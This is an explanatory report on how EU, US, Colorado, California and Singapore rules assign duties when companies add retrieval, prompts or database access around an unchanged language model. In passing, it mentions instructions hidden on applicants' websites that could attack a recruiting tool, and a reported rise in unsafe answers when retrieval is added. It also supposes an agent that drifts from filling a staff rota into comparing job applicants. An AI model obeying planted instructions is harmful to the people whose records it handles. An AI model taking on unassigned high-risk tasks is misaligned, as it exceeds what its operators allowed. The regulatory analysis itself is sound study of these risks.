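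The European Commission concedes that training computation is an imperfect proxy for capabilities. It defends the measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily, which matters most for small ones, and says it may revise the approach as technology changes. Measuring the change in capability would be a better guide in principle, but the harness experiments showed that the result depends on the tasks, the prompts and the number of attempts. Two honest companies could therefore reach different answers about the same product.

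A second gap concerns changes below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who should update the documentation when a small fine-tuning run changes a model's biases but creates no new provider. By implication the original developer remains responsible, although the modifier has no duty to tell it about the change. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require reports from customers, secure audit rights and restrict what customers may do. It is also unclear whether several small training runs count together towards the threshold. This second question does not arise for layers, because they add no training compute.

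The strongest argument for regulating more downstream companies is that otherwise nobody may have to check a dangerous change. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, the developer would have none for this change. The organisation would have none either, because a chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it spreads hate. A hostile system prompt could create a similar gap without fine-tuning.

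The first argument against placing duties downstream is that one developer may have many thousands of business customers, most of which lack the staff or the access to evaluate a frontier model. Hacker and Holweg themselves make a similar argument when they defend duties for the developers of coding models, saying that it is cheaper for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act downstream. Downstream duties can also create work elsewhere. The think tank CERRE observes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that when a modifier becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, this may have implications for the original provider too.

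For these layers, the argument from cost supports giving some duties to the model's developer and others to the company that builds or runs the system. The developer can train a model once to resist hidden instructions, which benefits every customer. But it cannot remove an old lending policy from the bank's index or restrict the bank's database account. The company that builds or runs the system can do those tasks at the lowest cost. That is a reason to give it duties for the system, but a poor reason to make it document and evaluate a model it did not train.

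### Documentation and rollback

In their taxonomy, Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model by criteria such as what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. They class both retrieval and prompting as "context injection" because these change the text the model receives but not its parameters. Being on the list does not imply that a technique is a substantial modification, which they treat as a separate question that depends on the purpose and the risk. Even if a layer is not legally a modification, someone may later have to explain how the system produced a particular answer.

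Because the weights are unchanged, the developer's documentation still describes the model accurately. The bank does not have to describe new training data or store a second copy of the network. But the documentation does not cover the bank's prompts, search settings or indexed files, so the bank has to record those itself.

How long a change lasts is harder to determine. According to Afdideh and colleagues, it depends on whether the change described is the text added to a single request or a configuration that a company maintains. The five passages in an officer's prompt disappear after the answer, but the index they came from may stay in use for years and change every night. A log of only the model's name and version would show none of these changes to the assistant.

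Unchanged weights also make it easier to undo a layer. The bank can switch off retrieval and have the original model back at once, whereas a company that has fine-tuned a model needs a saved copy of the old weights. Returning to last month's version of the assistant is harder, because the bank needs the old prompts, index and search settings, and the developer must still offer the same version of the model. Switching off the text-to-SQL layer also does not restore loan records that one of its queries has already changed.

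## Who is responsible for the assembled system under EU law?

A company that builds an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name is usually responsible for that system, even if it has not changed the model inside. The AI Act has separate duties for models and for systems, so leaving the weights unchanged affects only the model duties.

A provider's obligations depend mostly on the system's purpose. If that purpose makes the system high-risk, the provider has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and check its accuracy and robustness. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. The Act requires little or nothing for most other systems.

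A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, or if its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that could deny people a loan as examples. The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, because it answers questions about loans to companies and the Annex III entry on credit covers individuals. It would become high-risk if the bank used it to score applicants for personal loans, even if an officer reviewed every score. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

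### Four ways to become a system's provider

Under the AI Act's current definitions, a company is a system's provider if it develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The definition does not mention training. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds an assistant for its own loan officers is both the provider and the deployer. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

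Article 25 adds three ways to become the provider of a system that another company built. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn distributors, importers and deployers about all three.

| What the company does | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a system, or has one built, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Article 3 | A vendor adds retrieval and text-to-SQL to a rented model and sells the result as its own assistant |
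| Puts its name on an existing high-risk system | Article 25(1)(a) | A consultancy sells another firm's CV-screening tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which stays high-risk | Article 25(1)(b) | A retailer adds video analysis to a CV-screening tool |
| Changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk | Article 25(1)(c) | A bank uses a general-purpose assistant to score applicants for personal loans |

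The Article 25 rules apply only if the resulting system is high-risk. When a system is rebranded, the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. The draft guidelines mention no such option for a modified system or a changed purpose.

### Can a vendor that adds layers be only a distributor?

Some vendors accept that their product is an AI system but call themselves its distributor, as Unique AI does for most of its clients. Under the Act, a distributor is a company that supplies an AI system in the EU but is neither its provider nor its importer. A vendor can therefore be a distributor only if some other company is the system's provider.

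Supplying the model does not make its developer the provider of the vendor's system. OpenAI did not write the vendor's prompts, build its search index or connect its database. A vendor also cannot call itself a distributor of the model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the rules on general-purpose models cover only providers, while the rules on systems also cover distributors, importers and deployers.

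A vendor could counter that, under Article 25, a company can adjust another firm's finished, low-risk system without becoming its provider. The article has a special rule that makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies it, and this rule would be unnecessary if any change to any system had the same effect. The argument is plausible for a reseller that passes on a ready-made chatbot with some standard instructions.

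The argument is weaker for a vendor that rents only a model, because the vendor receives a component and builds the finished system itself. The Act's term for this role is "downstream provider", whether the model comes from the same company or another one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that integrates a model as a possible provider of the resulting system. To be the provider, the company must also market the system or put it into service under its own name.

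The Act does not specify a minimum amount of development, so the line between adjusting a system and building one is unclear. A chatbot with a paragraph of instructions and three uploaded files could count as either. A product with its own search index, database connection and chain of prompts is much more clearly a new system.

Installing the assistant in the bank's own cloud does not by itself make the bank the provider, because the definition of a provider doesn't mention hosting. Hosting does affect who can carry out particular duties. For example, the vendor may be unable to inspect logs and database accounts in the bank's cloud without the bank's help.

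Branding can change who the provider is. If the bank orders a custom assistant and gives it to staff under the bank's name, the bank has had a system developed and put it into service, so the bank is its provider. The vendor may still be the provider of a separate system, the general platform it sells to other clients under its own name.

A vendor can keep its system out of the high-risk category by consistently excluding high-risk uses, but this does not change who the provider is. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A platform whose terms forbid use in recruitment could still be high-risk if its sales page shows it ranking CVs. If a vendor presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses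 as part of the system's purpose.

### A duty that already applies to low-risk systems

System providers have duties even when their system is not high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required them to ensure people know when they are interacting with AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, with some exceptions. The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the marking duty applies to system providers but not directly to model providers.

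A vendor that has not modified the model can therefore owe a duty that the model's developer does not, and may need the developer's help to meet it. One way to mark plain text is to influence which words the model's software chooses, but a company that rents a model often cannot control that step. Slaughter and May report that vendors are asking developers to supply marking tools, and that the Commission encourages developers to do so.

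The Commission has exempted texts of up to 200 tokens, according to Slaughter and May. The bank's one-sentence answer about 37 overdue loans would be short enough, but a long letter drafted by the email chain might not be.

### When a layer counts as a substantial modification

For high-risk systems, the Act's test for modification covers the whole system, so adding a layer such as retrieval can count as a modification even though the model's weights stay the same. A change made after the system goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

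In a June 2026 paper for CERRE on evolving AI systems, Daniel Schnurr proposes that future guidance list the kinds of changes that may alter a system's risks. The list separates changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, from changes to the system. The system-level examples are external tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. Retrieval, text-to-SQL and prompt chaining fit this category. A provider would have to check the effects of any listed change, but being on the list would not in itself make a change substantial.

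Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial. Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

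| Change | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all advertised jobs | It affects more people, but the purpose is still recruitment |
| HR retrains the model every so often on the latest applications | Performance may shift slightly between demographic groups |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The risk may change although the code and training data do not |
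| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Accuracy changes significantly, but the initial assessment may have allowed for upgrades |

The scoring change in the third row is much like a layer that leaves the model unmodified, because it can change who is shortlisted without changing the network's parameters.

Providers have some control over the result because they decide what the initial assessment covers. The provider of a high-risk tool with retrieval could plan for nightly updates to its document index, set limits on what the index may contain, and test the tool within those limits. An ordinary update would then be a planned change, but giving the tool permission to alter personnel records would not be unless the provider had assessed that too. A broad initial assessment takes more work at the start but saves the provider and its customers some later reassessments.

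The AI Act's concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, as CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

CERRE also recommends learning from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The test in that guidance is whether an update introduces new ways to attack a product, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. If the retailer's tool started to retrieve applicants' personal websites, an applicant could hide instructions for the model there, which would be a new way to attack the tool. If the tool could also write to the HR database,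 a successful attack could do more damage. Both changes would be reasons to reassess the tool, even though the model is the same.

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. With language models it can be hard to know which aspects those are. In the tests of prompt chains, for example, instructions to look hard for bias lowered accuracy. A provider that adds a review step to improve fairness should therefore also retest accuracy.

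A series of small changes could add up to a large one without any of them being substantial. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require periodic reassessments to catch this, but warns about the cost. It otherwise favours excluding routine updates from the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series of papers and have a commercial interest in a high threshold, although the paper gives only the author's views. The argument about discouraging repairs is still sound, because a provider might leave a known fault in place if every corrected prompt required a new assessment.

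### A recruiting tool, an HR assistant and a missing baseline

Another of CERRE's cases starts with a general-purpose chat system that is not high-risk. A company connects to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company's software fills a prompt template with a job description and a batch of CVs, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose to recruitment.

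The technique does not affect this result. If the company used the same template to rank stationery suppliers, the system would not be high-risk. A complex chain with retrieval and database access could also fall outside the high-risk category if it only helped staff find office policies.

The answer is less clear if the company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Some HR staff might use it to summarise CVs and rank the candidates themselves, while others might ask it to compare candidates systematically. CERRE doubts that it is easy to determine legally when such use amounts to a new purpose. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a high one would let an employer screen applicants with AI and avoid the rules by never calling the assistant a recruiting tool.

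Layers can make an employer's claim that the assistant is only for general use more or less convincing. If the assistant has no access to applicants' files, HR staff must paste in each CV. If the employer indexes every application and adds a database function that sorts candidates by score, it has equipped the assistant for recruitment. These additions would be useful evidence of the assistant's purpose, though the Act does not set out a test based on them.

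The Act defines a substantial modification as a departure from the initial conformity assessment, but a general-purpose system that was never high-risk has no such assessment. If its provider adds web search, planning and the ability to act, the change may greatly increase the risk without counting as a substantial modification.

The rule on changed purposes does not fully close this gap. Schnurr describes an agent that takes part in a high-risk activity as one step towards a broader goal, although no one deployed it for that activity. For instance, an agent asked to fill next month's staff rota might start comparing job applicants. Article 25 assigns responsibility to whoever changed the purpose, but in this case it may be that neither the agent's provider nor the employer decided to change it. CERRE calls for guidance on how to divide responsibility between them.

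### Four hospital systems that affect one another

A chain of systems can become riskier even if no one substantially modifies any of them. CERRE imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give.
- System C monitors patients after surgery, with tighter alarm thresholds for those whom System A classed as high-risk.
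- System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor planned for such updates, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores Systems B and C now receive are distributed differently from those used to validate them.

For example, suppose System A used to class 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now classes 150. System C will then apply its tight thresholds to 50 fewer patients. That may be appropriate if the new scores are better, but nobody has tested System C's alarms on patients grouped this way. System C could miss more emergencies even though its code and weights are unchanged.

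The European Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. In a passage quoted by Slaughter and May, they treat several AI systems that form a more complex one as a single system for deciding whether it is high-risk. Arthur Cox notes that this also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting recruitment into separate calls for extracting qualifications, scoring them and writing the shortlist.

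In the hospital, however, the individual systems are already clearly high-risk. It is unclear who must check the combination after an update. System A's vendor may not know how the hospital uses that system's scores, and System C's vendor may not know that those scores have changed. The hospital connected the systems, so it is well placed to notice the dependency, but it may lack the technical information to test it. The hospital is arguably the provider of the combined system, since it had the connections built for its own use. CERRE leaves open how responsibility should be allocated, and Slaughter and May find that the guidance still does not settle where one system ends and another begins.

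### What suppliers owe the company that builds the system

A system provider that did not train the model needs information from the company that did. Article 53 requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty if they meet certain conditions and the model does not pose systemic risk.

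Under Article 25, if a customer becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by modifying a system or changing its purpose, the original provider must share necessary information and give reasonable technical access and assistance. The original provider does not owe this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, though this exclusion does not change its own status as a provider.

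That protection may be incomplete. A separate paragraph requires companies that supply tools, components or services for a high-risk system to set out the necessary information and assistance in a written agreement with its provider, and CERRE points out that this requirement has no matching exception. A search company might therefore forbid high-risk uses and still owe assistance when a customer builds its search engine into a recruiting tool.

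The Act also does not seem to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a provider that serves thousands of customers through an API cannot easily find out for itself. Slaughter and May see an element of "legal fiction" in the idea that a user can take over a provider's duties, because many of those duties require knowledge or control that only the original provider has. The recruiting company, for example, can test how often its tool overlooks qualified women, but it cannot examine the model's training data.

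For the most advanced models, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also addresses the tools and systems that customers use with a model. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate a model with tools and scaffolding like those they expect in actual use. They also agree to update their risk report if new tools or a material change in how systems integrate the model undermines the report's conclusions. The European Commission's FAQ cites several of the Code's passages on autonomy and use in agents as ways for developers to meet their duty to manage systemic risk.

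These tests are about large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and cannot cover a particular bank's files or permissions. Hacker and Holweg propose that testing happen in two rounds. The developer would test the base model in a general setting with standard benchmarks, and the company that customises it would test the adapted version in its intended use.

### Liability when someone is harmed

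The AI Act lets authorities fine companies and order corrections, but it does not provide compensation for injured people. Compensation is mainly governed by national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

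A manufacturer under the Directive is a company that develops a product, has one made, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. The vendor of an assistant built on a rented model is therefore the manufacturer of the assistant, regardless of whether the vendor modified the model or whether the system is high-risk. The model's developer may also be liable if the model is a defective component.

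Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damage to property that is not used solely for business, and the loss of private data. If a faulty query marks every loan in the bank's records as repaid, the bank has to rely on its contract with the vendor. A customer who loses money because the assistant misstated a lending rule would not normally have a claim either, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. National law may offer other remedies.

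The Directive is a better fit for Hacker and Holweg's example of a worker harmed by an outdated maintenance instruction. The worker could argue that a maintenance assistant is defective if it presents withdrawn instructions as current. The vendor might reply that the error was in the manual, and the Directive's preamble does exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The worker could answer that the software was defective because it didn't check whether the manual was still valid. It is uncertain how courts will distinguish defective software from incorrect information.

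Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the Directive and may be liable for the model's defects. They want the AI Act and the Directive to use the same concept, so that a company is a "new provider" of a model under the Act exactly when it is a "new manufacturer" under the Directive. Companies would then face one test for the same change instead of two. This matters less for a vendor that only adds layers around the model, because it is still the manufacturer of the system it built even if it is not the manufacturer of a new model.

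Hacker and Holweg suggest working out who caused a harmful output by keeping a copy of the base model and running the same request through it. If the base model does not produce the harm under standard conditions, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. The base model's developer would then generally not be responsible, with exceptions such as failing to warn about known limitations. The test is easy when the model is unmodified, because the vendor can switch off the layers built around it.

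The test identifies what triggered the harm, but it can be unfair as a way to assign blame. In the Wikipedia experiment, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful questions without documents and 9.2% with them. At least 96% of the unsafe answers with documents were therefore to questions that the base model had handled safely:

$$\frac{9.2 - 0.3}{9.2} \approx 96.7\%$$

The test would attribute nearly all of these answers to whoever added retrieval, even though most of the documents were harmless. But the developer sells a model that customers will predictably use with documents, and could train it to keep refusing when documents are present. A fairer test would also depend on whether the weakness appears with a typical retrieval layer. If it does, the model may be defective, or the developer may have failed to warn adequately. The case against a vendor is stronger if the weakness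 appears only with that vendor's documents and prompts.

Hacker and Holweg rank retrieval near the low end of their scale of customisation, above prompting and settings such as temperature but below fine-tuning. They expect a company to have more influence on the output the more it customises the model. The amount of customisation is a reasonable guide to how much technical work a company has done, but a poor measure of its responsibility for a particular accident, because extensive fine-tuning on the company's writing style may do no harm and retrieving a single outdated page can lead to an injury.

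### Dates and missing guidance

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The reasons given in its preamble include delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

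| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for systems, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk purposes in Annex III, such as recruitment and personal credit scoring |
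| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems that were on the market before the Act's cut-off date are also generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. An employer that adds retrieval or database access to an old recruiting tool could end this exemption without changing the model.

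The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that companies could comment until 23 July. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Like the guidelines on general-purpose models, the final version will not be binding.

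The guidelines most relevant to added layers are at an earlier stage. The European Commission states in a footnote to the May draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on substantial modification. In September 2026, Slaughter and May still found little guidance on how a company becomes a provider by accident, including whether using a system for a new high-risk task is enough to change its purpose.

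Technical standards are also late. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider that follows such standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. For now, a company that wants to add a layer to a recruiting tool has to judge for itself whether the change is substantial, and keep the test results that support its decision.

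## How do rules outside the EU treat an unchanged model inside a changed system?

Rules outside the EU differ on which changes give a company new obligations. Some depend on how much computation was used in training, others on what a system is for or how it performs. Suppose the bank operates in the United States and adds an archive of past lending decisions, with the officers' reasons, to its assistant's search index. The model, the prompts and the search software stay the same.

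### US bank supervision

Until April 2026, US bank supervisors used the word "model" for much more than a formula or a trained network. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the original guidance in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a later copy of that text, divides a model into three components: one delivers data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one reports the estimates in a usable form.

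The guidance advised banks to validate all three components, even in vendor products, and to validate material changes. Validation meant checking that a model worked as intended for its business use, generally by people who had neither built nor used it. A bank that switched its credit-scoring formula to a new source of income data would not have been able to skip validation on the grounds that the formula was the same.

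The old guidance less clearly covered a language model's answers, because it applied only to methods with quantitative output. The assistant's summary of a lending policy is text. Its count of overdue loans is a number, but the database produces it by counting, not estimating. A footnote said that more qualitative methods outside the definition should still have rigorous controls, so the bank would have needed some control over the new archive, but not necessarily a full validation.

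All three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer lists the three components. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The assistant is therefore outside the guidance with or without the archive, and the bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management.

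The new guidance could still affect the assistant indirectly, because it covers conventional statistical models. If the email chain began passing the loan amount it extracts to a formula that estimates default risk, the formula would be in scope. The Federal Reserve lists input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so rewording the extraction prompt could affect the formula's risk by changing its inputs.

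The guidance is not binding, even for models in scope. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also said the agencies planned to request information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

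In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly for those kinds of AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying risk by possible consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and how much human oversight remains, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

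The OCC's approach covers the whole system. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record, before deployment and after a material change, which data and systems the AI can access and what actions it can take. The bank may also reassess the risk after such a change, and revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

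The archive is new data, so the suggestion about privacy applies. Whether the archive is also a material change depends on how officers use it. Looking up the wording of old letters changes little. But if officers begin to follow the assistant's account of similar cases, a misleading answer could affect a loan, and past bias could carry over into new decisions. The framework creates no enforceable duty in either case, though existing credit and privacy laws still apply.

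State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for medical devices, which applies whether or not a network's weights have changed. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use.

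If a device uses a language model to recommend drug doses from clinical guidelines, replacing the guidelines could change a dose, and rewriting the prompt could make the device omit a warning. Either change could require a new submission. The manufacturer must first judge whether it does, but a prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording, as Gringras's tests of bias-checking instructions showed.

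Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed a manufacturer to get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

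For the dosing device, a plan could allow quarterly updates to the guidelines if each new version passes a fixed set of test cases. Such a plan would not cover adding guidelines for children to a device cleared only for adults. It also would not cover changes to the prompt unless the manufacturer had included them and a way to test them.

The bank's assistant is not a medical device, so the bank has no duty to the FDA when it adds the archive. If a similar rule applied to lending, the bank would have to judge whether the archive could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the assistant's answers. The bank could avoid repeated reviews by specifying in advance which kinds of documents it might add and which tests the assistant must pass afterwards.

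### Colorado's two kinds of change

Colorado's new AI law distinguishes a change in a system's use from a change in its performance. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

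The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about people's access to things such as jobs, housing and loans. It defines two kinds of change:

- An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters the use for which a system is intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted.
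- A "material update" is a new version or other update that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. An update that affects the developer's stated intended use also counts.

The second definition covers model parameters, associated software and default settings, so a vendor can make a material update without retraining the model. Routine maintenance and bug fixes count only if they materially affect performance or the stated use.

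A developer must tell the companies that use its system about either kind of change. Anyone who modifies a system so that the law begins to cover it also becomes a developer. The exception is a company that develops and uses a system internally without offering it to others for such decisions. If an unaffiliated company changes a system's intended use, the earlier developer no longer counts as a developer.

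Adding the archive to the bank's current assistant probably creates no duty in Colorado, because the assistant answers questions about loans to companies and the state's law protects individuals. The law also excludes tools used solely to summarise or present information for human review.

That changes if officers use the assistant for personal loans and it starts using the archive to recommend approval or refusal. The law covers a recommendation that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in the decision. A bank that built the assistant for its own staff would be a deployer (a company that uses a covered system), not a developer. It would have to tell applicants about the system before using it and explain the system's role within 30 days of a refusal. Rejected applicants could also request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable.

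A rejected applicant can also ask for the sources of personal data that the system used. The archive could be one of those sources, so adding it might change what the bank has to disclose even if no applicant's result changes. Notices that the bank already sends under federal credit law can satisfy the state's requirements if they contain the necessary information.

It is harder to say when a search result becomes a recommendation. If an officer asks what the bank decided in similar cases and the assistant lists five refusals, it has given no score or advice, but the list could still influence the officer. The law also covers an "other inference" that materially influences a decision, and it is debatable whether the choice of those five cases counts as one.

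Responsibility is also unclear if the bank buys the assistant and loads the archive itself. The duty to report material updates falls on developers, but the vendor has not released an update and may not know that the archive exists. The bank has changed the system's answers, but it is a deployer. It must keep enough records to show that it complies with the law, which doesn't clearly require it to test whether the archive has made the assistant less accurate.

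The state's attorney general must still adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027. The October draft included a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision, which could affect the case of the five refusals. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear.

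Crenshaw also objected that the state had published no estimate of the costs. The attorney general's office had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber considers this too vague to plan around. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for compliance, so it has an interest in delay. Its complaint about timing is still reasonable, because a bank cannot finish designing a notice while the required contents are in draft.

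### California's count of training computation

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵:

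$$9 \times 10^{25} + 2 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

The fine-tuning takes the model over the threshold. Unlike the EU's one-third criterion, California's count adds the modification to the original training.

The archive adds nothing to the count, as under the EU criterion. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but the bank has not released such a version.

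### Application testing in Singapore

Singapore has used voluntary guidance to encourage companies to test the finished application. In 2025, its media and technology regulator (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers.

The pilot found that participants often had trouble deciding what to test and rarely had suitable test data ready. Its report recommended checking intermediate steps as well as final answers, and using language models as graders only carefully and with human calibration. For the bank, checking intermediate steps would mean looking at which past decisions the search returns before judging the assistant's answer. Otherwise, a tester might blame the model for a mistake in the search.

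The pilot did not legally require companies to repeat the tests after adding an archive. A company that follows the pilot's approach still has to decide which changes justify testing again.

### Training, purpose and performance

These regimes use three basic triggers, sometimes in combination. The FDA's rule, for example, covers changes in both purpose and performance.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
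|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Large-scale retraining, even before anyone has found a use for the result | Retrieval, prompts and permissions, as well as cheap fine-tuning with large effects |
| Purpose | A move from answering policy questions to recommending loan refusals, even if no code changes | A system that becomes less accurate or less secure while doing the same job |
| Performance or safety | A harmful change to weights, prompts or documents, if tests reveal it | Effects that the tests do not cover |

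A bank that only adds documents can tell with almost no effort that it is below a training threshold, because it knows it has not trained the model. But the threshold would miss weakened refusals like those in An and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment.

Rules based on purpose also take fairly little work to check, as long as staff use the system as planned. The bank has to know what its officers do with the assistant, so it may have to monitor their use as well as read the product description. If Colorado's law covers a use, notices, records and human review take more work, and that work recurs with each decision even if the bank never changes the assistant again.

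Performance rules require a comparison, which can be expensive. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 2% of questions, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 3% after adding the archive. A common statistical standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the bank tests each version on a separate sample, the number of questions needed per version is about:

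$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.03-0.02)^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

At two minutes per answer, grading both versions would take about 250 hours. Using the same questions for both could reduce the work, and automated grading would be faster but would need checking. A small bank is unlikely to repeat such a test every time someone adds a file. A plan like the FDA's sets the tests once and allows routine updates within agreed limits, so the bank wouldn't have to design new tests for each update, but it would still have to run the existing ones.
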